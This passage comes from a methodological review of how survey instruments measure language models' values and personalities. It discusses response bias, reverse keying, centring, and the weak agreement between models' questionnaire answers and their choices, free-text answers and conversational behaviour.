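For comparison, the difference between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and between the United States and Iran 0.046. When Mistral 7B reasons before answering, it is closer to Americans than Iranians are if the researcher averages many samples, but four times as far from them as Iranians are if the researcher uses greedy decoding.

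Sampling improved the match in all eight comparisons, partly because a single answer has to be one of the options, while an average of many answers can fall between them, as a country's average does. Libovický found that this measure needs about 100 samples to become stable, and most earlier studies used between one and ten. Reasoning did not consistently improve the match. With sampling, it brought Mistral 7B closer to Americans but moved EuroLLM 9B further away.

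Libovický's other measure, the self-correlation distance, is based on how answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. For each pair of questions, Libovický calculated the correlation between the answers, across respondents for a country and across repeated conversations for a model. This produces a table of correlations for each country or model, and the distance is the overall size of the difference between two tables.

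This distance ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 between the United States and the five other countries in the study, and from 1.17 to 2.13 between Americans and the models answering in English. Mistral 7B's best setting by average answers had a squared difference of only 0.022 but a self-correlation distance of 1.62. Its answers also correlated more strongly with one another than Americans' answers did. A model can therefore match a country's average answers even when the correlations between its answers differ from that country's.

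This matters for comparing frameworks because the correlation between two value scales depends on the correlations between their questions. If a model's answers are more strongly correlated than people's, two scales may agree across its runs even though they measure different things in humans. Libovický interprets the strong correlations as overly rigid opinions. However, each model answered all the questions in one conversation and could see its earlier replies. A model that started with high numbers and kept giving them would produce strong correlations between many questions, regardless of their content.

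## Evidence on response bias

A response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of a scale, or with one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. Unlike random error, it can persist however many times the survey is repeated. Suppose that a model answers 3 to all 24 scored items of Hofstede's Values Survey Module. Hofstede's formulas use differences between items, which are all zero in this case, so the model's score on each of the six dimensions equals the constant that the researcher adds. If that constant is 50, the nearest of the nine countries whose scores Zhong and colleagues list is South Africa, at a distance of 29 points, followed by Brazil at 36. The researcher could report that the model has South African values, although its answers did not depend on the questions.

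*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) found that five of 56 models gave the same number in reply to all 300 items of a personality inventory. Most of the others had a milder form of the same problem.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

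Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait, b_i is the respondent's bias and ε_ij is random error. This is a special case of the general trait-method equation, with the bias as the method part. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreeing indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, where agreeing indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

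With enough items the random error averages out, and a respondent's mean answers to the two kinds of item are

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the means of the forward and reverse items in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait of 4 and a bias of 0.5 will average 4.5 on the forward items and 2.5 on the reverse items. Adding half the difference between the means to the scale's midpoint gives the trait (3 + 1 = 4). Subtracting the midpoint from half their sum gives the bias (3.5 − 3 = 0.5).

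The same two means show what makes respondents differ from one another. Since 2m is a constant, the covariance of the means across respondents is

Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the covariance is negative, and if they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. This holds even if trait and bias are related, because the two cross terms cancel. If they are unrelated, each mean has a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and the correlation ρ between the means gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

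bias share = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

### Models and people on the same items

Meyer and colleagues gave 29 instruments, counting each scale separately, to 56 models trained to follow instructions. Of these models, 46 had openly available weights and ten were proprietary models current in spring 2026, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Five of the instruments were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO inventory, for which the researchers had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 were questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk, which 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory. The researchers presented each item to the models in a new conversation, with no persona and at temperature zero.

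| Trait | Correlation of forward and reverse means, 56 models | The same, 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

People who say they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool, whereas models that say they worry also tend to say they keep their cool. By the formula above, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Leaving out the five models that always gave the same number lowers the models' correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, still far from the human pattern.

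These shares describe differences between respondents, not the typical answer. If every model were equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute no variation, and even a tiny bias would account for all the differences between models. A large share therefore doesn't prove that models have no dispositions. However, the models' estimated traits cluster near the midpoint of each scale, so there is little sign of a strong shared disposition. The results don't contradict the high correlations that Serapio-García and colleagues found between two personality inventories, because the prompts in that study contained different biographies, which created variation in the trait that models without a persona do not have.

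More capable models show less response bias, but they still show some. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with the number of parameters (−0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait), and none of these correlations was statistically significant. The proprietary models were typically as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Across the personality and risk instruments with both kinds of item, the average size of the bias on a normalised scale was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average human profile.

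### Consistency without a trait

Response bias also makes Cronbach's alpha misleading. If all the items are forward-keyed, a model that tends to pick high numbers gives high answers to all of them, and the items correlate as if they measured one trait. The models' alphas reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. When an instrument had about as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha dropped as low as −0.52 on one gambling task.

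Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. Meyer and colleagues repeated the test with earlier items visible or hidden, with the answer options in either order, and with the models' answer probabilities in place of generated text. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten combinations. Difficulty with words such as "not" is also unlikely to explain the result, since removing the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the forward-reverse correlations by at most 0.08.

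This matters for value surveys because many of them have few or no reverse-keyed items. *The immorality of too much money* used the MFQ-2 in 20 nations and reported an alpha for the care foundation of 0.86 in Argentina and 0.88 in Belgium. Response bias alone could produce similar alphas across a set of language models, so they would not be enough to show that the scale works equally well for those models.

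Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk preference, not cultural values. Extending their results to value surveys is an inference, though it seems reasonable because the surveys use similar rating scales. The size of the bias may well differ, as it did between risk instruments (0.51 on average) and personality instruments (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests than about risk instruments. If so, the bias in famous value surveys may be closer to that in personality instruments.

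### Half a point added to every answer

The effect of a bias on a value score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model's bias raises its average answer to every question by 0.5, for example by raising half of its answers by one step. The following table uses invented answers.

| Score | Without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| MFQ-2, mean for authority | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire, security, raw | 4.5 | 5.0 |
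| Portrait Values Questionnaire, security, centred | 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 | 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5 |
| Hofstede's power distance, before the constant | 35 × (2.5 − 2.0) + 25 × (3.0 − 2.5) = 30 | 35 × (3.0 − 2.5) + 25 × (3.5 − 3.0) = 30 |

#### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

If all six items for an MFQ-2 foundation are forward-keyed, as the calculation assumes, the whole half point is added to its score. The same happens to the other five foundations, so the model appears to care more about equality as well as authority, loyalty and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, separated equality from proportionality (the view that rewards should match contributions) because a person can favour one without the other. A bias that differs between models would make the two scores rise and fall together across models even if the values themselves did not.

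Because scores cannot exceed 5.0, response bias also distorts the differences between values. A bias that raises the mean for authority from 3.4 to 3.9 can raise a mean of 4.8 for care only to 5.0, which shrinks the gap between them from 1.4 to 1.1. The model then seems more traditional in its priorities as well as more moral in general.

#### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The 21-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire also has no reverse-keyed items. The scoring guide from GESIS, a German social-science institute, lists two portraits for each value and three for universalism, and all of them describe someone to whom the value matters. When researchers compare priorities or correlate values with other variables, the guide recommends centring, which means subtracting the respondent's average over all 21 items from each value score. This removes a constant bias, because the bias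 raises the score and the average equally.

However, the bias is constant only if every rating can move. Suppose a model gives the top rating of 6 to all seven portraits for benevolence, universalism and self-direction, so that only the other 14 ratings can rise. A bias of 0.5 then raises the overall average by 14 × 0.5 / 21 = 0.33. The centred score for benevolence falls by 0.33, and the one for power rises by 0.17. Centring turns a general preference for high ratings into an apparent shift from benevolence to power. Chat models that endorse every prosocial statement as strongly as possible are especially prone to this error.

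The printed questionnaire numbers the options from 1, "very much like me", to 6, "not like me at all", and researchers reverse the numbers before scoring. A preference for high numbers therefore lowers the raw scores, while a preference for the words "like me" raises them. Four of the six options express at least a little similarity, so a model that always chooses an option near the middle will seem to endorse every value slightly. Schwartz explains that people use the positive side more often, so extra options there allow finer distinctions.

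#### Hofstede's module

Hofstede's formulas remove a constant bias because each one subtracts one item from another with the same weight. In the coding that Gerlach and Eriksson took from the manual, two of the four items on each of the three scales they tested are reverse-coded. The module therefore has the balance of regular and reverse-coded items that the MFQ-2 and the portrait questionnaire seem to lack. Studies of models print slightly different weights for the second pair of items in masculinity: *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) gives 35 and *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) gives 25. A constant bias cancels with either weight, but if a model's answers to the two items differ by two steps, the two formulas will produce scores 20 points apart.

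The subtraction works only for a preference for certain numbers. In Geert Hofstede BV's questionnaire, the same number means different things on different items. On item 20, about how often subordinates fear to contradict their boss, 1 is "never" and 5 is "always". On item 23, about avoiding two bosses, 1 is "strongly agree". A model that tends to affirm whatever a question suggests will choose a higher number on item 20 and a lower one on item 23. If each answer moves by 0.5, power distance changes by

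25 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 25 points

If the habit affects only agree-disagree statements, item 20 does not change and the power distance score changes by 12.5 points. In both cases, the first half of the formula is unaffected as long as no answer is at the end of the scale, because items 07 and 02 use the same importance scale and the habit shifts them equally. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues list power distance scores of 40 for the United States, 54 for Japan and 80 for China.

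Individualism and masculinity are less vulnerable, since all their items are ratings of importance. Uncertainty avoidance is more vulnerable to a preference for favourable answers. Its formula includes 40 × (m18 − m15), where item 18 is about the respondent's health, with 1 as "very good", and item 15 is about feeling nervous or tense, with 5 as "never". Answering "very good" and "never" contributes 40 × (1 − 5) = −160 points, while the middle answer on both items contributes 0. Reverse-keyed items do not correct this bias because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, a respondent who wants to look good agrees with flattering statements and rejects unflattering ones, which makes the effect indistinguishable from a trait.

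#### Questions on the cultural map

Higher numbers do not indicate the same values on all ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. A preference for high numbers raises a model's rating of how acceptable abortion is, which moves it towards secular-rational values, but also its rating of how important God is, which moves it back towards traditional values. The effect of a half-point shift also varies by question, from 0.17 standard deviations where the standard deviation is 3 to 0.67 where it is 0.75. The scoring rule corrects for none of this, so the net effect depends on the loadings and on whether the model favours high numbers, first options or affirmative words.

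### False agreement and false disagreement

Response bias can strongly affect comparisons between surveys. Suppose bias accounts for a share p of the variation in a forward-keyed scale, as it did in the personality inventory, and both scales have enough items to make random error negligible. The table compares a p of 0.85, typical of the models, with a p of 0.12, typical of people.

| Two scales | Expected correlation | Models (p = 0.85) | People (p = 0.12) |
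|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated values, both forward-keyed, same bias | p | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Unrelated values, both forward-keyed, biases correlated at 0.5 | 0.5p | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Same value, one forward-keyed and one balanced | √(1 − p) | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Same value, one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed, same bias | 1 − 2p | −0.70 | 0.76 |

Response bias in language models could make two surveys of unrelated values appear to agree almost perfectly, or make two surveys of the same value appear to be opposites. The same surveys would give roughly correct results in people.

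Because of how the value surveys are keyed, response bias is likely to make some pairs agree too well and others too little. The MFQ-2 and the uncentred portrait questionnaire both consist of ratings that run in one direction, so they should agree too well across models. The MFQ-2 and Hofstede's module should agree too little, because only Hofstede's scoring removes a constant bias. The result can also depend on how the researcher scores a survey. If correlations between the MFQ-2 and the portrait questionnaire are high with raw scores but fall sharply after centring, a shared bias is the most likely reason.

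Two surveys can agree falsely if a model's response bias carries over from one to the other. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable in direction and size within an inventory, but less stable across different kinds of instrument, such as questionnaires and gambling tasks. Two rating questionnaires are therefore more likely to agree falsely than a questionnaire and a behavioural task. Behavioural tasks have their own biases, however, such as a preference for options in a certain position.

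### Acquiescence and its opposite

In surveys of people, the best-known response bias is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In Meyer and colleagues' data, some language models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so researchers cannot correct all of them in the same direction. This split also counts against the explanation that chat training causes the bias by teaching models to please users, since that should push most models towards agreement.

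*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested directly whether models tend to agree with statements. Five models, since replaced by newer ones, answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the neutral version, the models chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. In English, the plain yes-or-no version increased the number of answers against the first option by 31% to 203%. The models were therefore less likely to affirm a statement than to choose the same answer from a pair. The wording also affected answers in German and Polish, but in no consistent direction.

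Braun concludes that models answering in English are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the counts support a different reading. The first three columns of the table each show how often a model accepted the first option, out of 3,394 English questions. A model that answered only by content would have the same count in all three columns.

| Model | Chose the first option (neutral) | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "yes" in both yes-or-no versions |
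|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 1,390 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 734 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,605 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 269 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,476 | 49% |

Answering "no" to the "disagree" question accepts the first option, so the "no" answers should be compared with the first column. By that comparison, all five models said "no" too rarely. Braun instead compared the "no" answers with the neutral choices of the second option, and found more "no" answers for four of the five models. The last column follows the logic of forward and reverse items, by which a model with no preference for "yes" or "no" would say "yes" to half of the questions in the two versions combined. Four models said "yes" more often than that, and GPT-4o came close to half.

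The English results therefore suggest that models tended to disagree with the statement offered rather than to say "no". Some models may also have misread "disagree" as "agree", which would raise the number of "yes" answers. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations, and a preference for the option named first may have inflated the neutral column. All the questions called for judgements about legal texts rather than statements of values. Braun reports that an earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues, which used 176 questions and an older generation of models, found no consistent pattern of acquiescence either. A correction that assumes every model agrees too readily would make some scores less accurate.

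### Corrections and their costs

Balanced keying is the most dependable correction, because it removes a constant bias in either direction and lets the researcher measure it. However, people's answers become somewhat less consistent as the number of reverse-keyed items grows. The loss is greater in models, for which Meyer and colleagues found almost no consistency left on balanced instruments. A balanced value survey might therefore produce unbiased scores that are too noisy to rank models.

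Adding reverse-keyed items to an established survey also requires new validation. Meyer and colleagues suggest instead reversing the response scale on half of the items, which would keep the wording unchanged, but nobody has tested this. Reversing the scale on all of the items, as in one of their conditions, does not help, because all the items are still keyed in the same direction. Measuring a model's bias on a personality inventory and subtracting it from the model's value survey scores is risky, because the bias may differ between the two.

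Centring needs no new items, but it discards the respondent's general level of endorsement. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, tested its effect in five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. The average rating correlated at 0.978 to 0.995 with the first principal component of the ten values. That component accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation, so centring removes a large part of it. Borg and Bardi argue that some of what is removed is meaningful, because a person who rates every value as important may be more guided by values in general.

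Centring can also change correlations with other measures. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which valuing power correlated with agreeableness at −0.57 with centred ratings but at −0.25 with raw ones. Because centred scores sum to zero, ten unrelated values with equal variance correlate with one another at −1/9, or about −0.11, after centring. A researcher who compares centred scores from one survey with raw scores from another may mistake these effects for a disagreement between the theories.

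A language model's average rating is harder to interpret. A high average could reflect a preference for high numbers or a real readiness to endorse many values, and a survey without reverse-keyed items can't distinguish the two. Alongside the centred scores, researchers can at least report the average rating and the number of answers at either end of the scale, where centring fails.

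## Questionnaire answers compared with choices, free text and behaviour

Studies that use a single theory of values and change only how the answers are elicited isolate the effect of the method better than comparisons of frameworks do. The value studies below all use Schwartz's ten values, and another study uses traits specific to chatbots.

### The same situations in three formats

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) presented 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models, 20 trained to follow instructions and 15 base models. The situations came from four existing collections, which cover everyday dilemmas, moral choices, AI policy and requests for advice. Each situation has two or five written responses.

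In the rating format, the model saw one response at a time and picked one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the choice format, it picked one of two responses, and each pair appeared in both orders. In the free-answer format, it wrote its own advice without seeing the responses. The models also completed the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), whose portraits do not correspond to the situations.

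A program then scored how strongly each text supported or opposed each of the ten values. When models rated or chose between written responses, the program scored those responses, and a model's profile depended on which ones it preferred. When models answered freely, the program scored their own text. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the ten values within each model and correlated the rankings.

| Formats compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range |
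|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| PVQ-40 and free answers | 14 | 0.037 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

Each correlation is calculated across the ten values of a single model, so it indicates whether that model's values fall in the same order in two formats, not whether the two formats rank the models alike. With only ten values, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero, and most of the correlations with free answers are lower. All 23 correlations between choices and free answers are positive, but many of the models are related, so these are not 23 independent results.

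The figure of 0.73 is probably too high because the ratings and choices concern the same written responses. If the program wrongly scores a response as expressing security, the error enters both profiles and makes them more alike. The free answers are new texts with their own errors, so part of the drop from 0.73 to 0.43 probably occurs because the texts are no longer shared, not because priorities changed.

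In another test, which did not use the program, Chetvergov and colleagues checked whether models chose the response they had earlier rated higher, counting a tie as half a match. All 17 configurations with usable data did so more often than chance. Ten of them, all trained to follow instructions, also passed every check for consistency across the four collections. The choices of these ten matched their ratings in 67% to 86% of cases, with a median of 73%.

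Even at this rate of agreement, a model's answers can differ sharply between methods. In a situation about divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. It then chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included this one, and in its free-text answer, it recommended consulting a lawyer.

#### Portraits and situations

The PVQ-40 and the free answers differ in both items and format, so either difference could explain the near-zero correlation between them. The average rankings of the values help to separate the two explanations.

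| Value | PVQ-40 | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The rankings from the PVQ-40 and from the ratings of responses correlate at 0.10, although both formats use a six-point "like me" scale. The rankings from ratings and from free answers correlate at 0.55. Switching from abstract portraits to concrete situations therefore seems to change the rankings more than switching from ratings to free answers. This comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of configurations and the program's errors affect every column except the first.

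### Scoring the values in a free answer

The value profile drawn from free-text answers also depends on who or what scores them. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same answers in five ways. Their main method found no value in 47% of the answers, while another, FULCRA, found several values in 96%. Universalism ranked ninth with the main method but first with a method that used a different classifier.

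The main method also combines how often a value appears with how favourably the model treats it. It detected universalism in only 4.5% of answers, but those answers almost always supported the value. It detected self-direction in 28% of answers, but their support was much weaker. A low rank in free text can therefore mean that a model seldom mentions a value, perhaps because few of the situations call for it, rather than that the model gives it low priority.

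Human annotators also disagreed when three of them labelled the values in each of 200 answers. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.415 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Chetvergov and colleagues compared three methods with the annotators' majority labels, and FULCRA came closest on the 91 answers for which they had matching output.

Chetvergov and colleagues do not average the formats into a single profile because their rules require usable value scores for at least 80% of the situations in every collection, and no configuration met this requirement. They treat a common profile across formats as unproven rather than disproved. Stimulation ranked first in GLM-4.7-Flash's ratings, self-direction in its choices and security in its free answers, so an averaged profile might not describe its answers in any of the three tasks.

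When models later had to choose between their own free answer and the written responses, all 17 configurations that met the study's requirements preferred their own. The median preference was 0.79, on a scale from −1 (always the written response) to 1 (always their own). This link between free answers and choices does not depend on the scoring program, but it may reflect the style or detail of the answers as much as their values, so it is weak evidence of a stable disposition.

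### Questionnaires and answers to real requests

The values that a text seems to express may differ from the values of the people who agree with it. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built the test items in *Value Portrait* around this distinction. They took 104 requests from chatbot logs and advice forums and had GPT-4o write five responses to each. They then asked 681 people to rate how similar the responses were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each response, and to complete the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire (PVQ-21). Han and colleagues linked a response to a value if the correlation between people's ratings of the response and their scores for that value was above 0.3 or below −0.3.

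They also had people rate texts from two older datasets in which annotators or models had labelled the values. Only 5% of the labels in one dataset and 10% in the other matched the values of the people who identified with the texts. Chetvergov and colleagues, who used the Value Portrait items as one of their four collections, similarly found that their programs' value scores for the responses were almost unrelated to the links derived from people.

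Up to two-fifths of these links could be due to chance. The 520 responses and ten values give 5,200 correlations, of which 549 passed the threshold of 0.3 in absolute value. With 46 raters, about 4% of correlations would pass by chance, so more than 200 would have passed even if the responses were unrelated to the values. Han and colleagues report high internal consistency when 44 models rated the items, with Cronbach's alphas of 0.76 to 0.96, but response bias can also produce high alphas.

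#### The probability of each response

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used these items to test whether questionnaires predict what models are likely to write. They gave eight open models the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21. They then presented the 104 requests and measured the probability that each model would produce each of the written responses. A model's score for a value v is

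score(v) = average over requests of [average of log P(response | request)]

where the inner average covers the responses to a request that are positively linked to v. The table shows how closely the rankings of the ten values agree.

| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 |
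| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 |

The PVQ-21 agreed with the probabilities about as poorly, at 0.28 on average. Unreliable questionnaire scores cannot explain the gap, because correcting for unreliability raises 0.31 only to 0.36 if the scores' reliability is taken to be 0.74. But the gap varies widely between models, and Qwen 2.5 7B has almost none.

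Song and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise which value a questionnaire item measures and so answer similar items alike. When they asked the models whether an item measured a given value, accuracy (F1 score, maximum 1) was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the Value Portrait items. On the PVQ-40, the value that an item measures explained 53% of the variation between a model's item scores, against 23% expected by chance. For the probabilities, the value linked to an item explained no more of the variation than expected by chance.

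They then rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. In a personality inventory, for example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained fell from 49% to 24% for the personality inventory, and it fell in all eight models. For the PVQ-40 it fell only from 53% to 43%, decreasing in five models, and the change was not statistically significant. The rewritten value items were still fairly easy to recognise, so this was a weak test of the explanation.

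Chat training appears to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the share explained from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ-40 but left it at about 45% on the rewritten version. Tuning also changed the response probabilities, but the values that rose or fell were not the ones that changed on the questionnaire.

#### Noise in the probability scores

The probability measure also gives long responses lower scores than short ones, whatever their content. The gap remained when Song and colleagues divided by length to check for this. But the formula doesn't compare a response with the four others to the same request. A value will score low if its responses belong to requests whose answers are hard to predict, even when the model gives those responses a higher probability than the alternatives. Together with the spurious links, this adds noise that would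 lower the correlations even if the questionnaires were valid.

Noise in the links can't be the whole explanation, because the items do predict people's ratings to some extent. Song and colleagues divided the human raters into five groups, estimated the links from four and tested them on the fifth. People gave higher ratings to responses that matched their questionnaire profiles. The linked value also explained 8% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2% by chance.

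However, the people rated the responses, while the models' scores were their probabilities of writing them. The human result shows that a questionnaire predicts which advice people agree with, but not that it predicts the advice they would give, which is closer to the models' task.

### Values in conflict

Dilemmas force a model to give up one value for another. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 dilemmas for *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, three for each of 12 pairs of opposed values. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, which sets achievement against benevolence. GPT-4o turned each dilemma into five detailed versions. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, explained what the person should do, and GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer expressed each of the two values, from 1 to 6.

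Zhang and colleagues compared the models' scores in the dilemmas with their PVQ-40 scores, after centring both. On average, tradition was 0.78 points higher in the dilemmas than on the questionnaire, self-direction 0.65 higher and benevolence 0.64 higher. Tradition and benevolence were higher in all ten models. Conformity was 0.99 points lower in the dilemmas, universalism 0.53 lower and power 0.38 lower. Zhang and colleagues describe these differences as a shift from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities.

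The average rankings in *STONIC* partly agree with this. Tradition again ranks higher in concrete situations than on the PVQ-40, and universalism ranks lower. But conformity rises from ninth on the questionnaire to third or higher in all the other formats, whereas it fell in the dilemmas. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues told the models in the questionnaire prompt to compare each portrait with the behavioural guidelines they were trained to follow. A model can easily find that a portrait of someone who always follows rules fits those guidelines, which would raise conformity on the questionnaire and make it appear to fall in the dilemmas.

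They do not report a correlation between the questionnaire and dilemma profiles. Their figure of 0.874 is the average correlation between the models' own PVQ-40 ratings and GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge, but it is not evidence that the questionnaire predicts answers to dilemmas.

#### Roles, pressure and criticism

The priorities also changed when Zhang and colleagues varied the prompt but kept the dilemmas the same. They asked each model to answer as someone who favours a value, as someone who opposes it, and with no role. The scores followed the expected order for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. When the researchers explicitly told two models to follow a single value, that value ranked first every time, even if it had been last before.

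Under time pressure, when models had to choose immediately and could not compromise, security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, and hedonism fell in all ten. Tradition fell by 0.54, after rising by 0.78 in the move from questionnaire to dilemma. For the average value, about eight of the ten models moved in the same direction, compared with about six expected by chance.

When asked to analyse the criticism that a value causes harm, every model still treated universalism and self-direction neutrally or favourably, but the average answer was critical for six other values, including tradition and achievement. This difference suggests that the last instruction does not entirely determine a model's values. It may also reflect how few people argue in print against tolerance or personal freedom.

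### Chosen actions and observed behaviour

Of these methods, a record of behaviour differs most from a questionnaire. *Knowing But Not Doing* goes partway towards one by comparing PVQ-40 answers with decisions about 3,000 situations from Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote an action for each of the ten values in every situation, and the respondent chose one of four actions. In one situation, a separated parent learns that their young son will meet the other parent's new partner. One option is to insist on being consulted about all future plans, and another is to propose a meeting to clarify their agreement.

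The questionnaire and the choices correlated at 0.32 for ten models and at 0.41 for 47 people, a difference too small to interpret. The models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00, so the ten models provide little more evidence than one model would. For a single profile of ten values, the 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from −0.39 to 0.79.

The choices may also reflect how good each written action is as advice, not only what respondents value. An action that expresses power will often be a poor way to settle a family dispute, so most respondents will avoid it whatever they think of power in general. This could partly explain the models' near-perfect agreement. It could also explain why the average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99, although individual people differed widely.

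Four of the models picked the action that expresses a named value 88.7% of the time, so a failure to understand the options does not explain the low correlation. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who holds the value, with the largest drop, 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. People repeated their choice only 69% of the time when the same question reappeared with its options reordered, which limits how high the human correlation could have been.

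Shen, Clark and Mitra earlier compared models' stated values with their value-informed actions. Song and colleagues list that work among several studies whose test items were not independently validated. In all this research, an "action" is still a model's answer to a question about what to do.

#### Self-descriptions and conversations

Contreras compared models' self-descriptions with their replies in ordinary conversations. Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered 300 items about typical chatbot tendencies 30 times. A factor analysis produced five traits, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. The models then replied to each of 20 prompts five times. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

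| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Model judges and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The questionnaire scores did not distinguish more guarded models from less guarded ones. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, so unreliable ratings do not explain the mismatch. After correction for unreliability, four of the five correlations are still between −0.18 and 0.26.

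Verbosity is a partial exception, with a corrected correlation of 0.71, but models' self-descriptions on this trait correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote. The intervals for single traits are wide (−0.33 to 0.47 for boldness, for example), so any one of them could have a moderate relationship. The interval for the average is narrower, at −0.07 to 0.18, which makes a moderate relationship across all five unlikely.

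Ratings and scenario choices disagreed even before either was compared with behaviour. Of the 300 items, 240 were statements to rate and 60 were short scenarios with four options. Contreras wrote both kinds to cover the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

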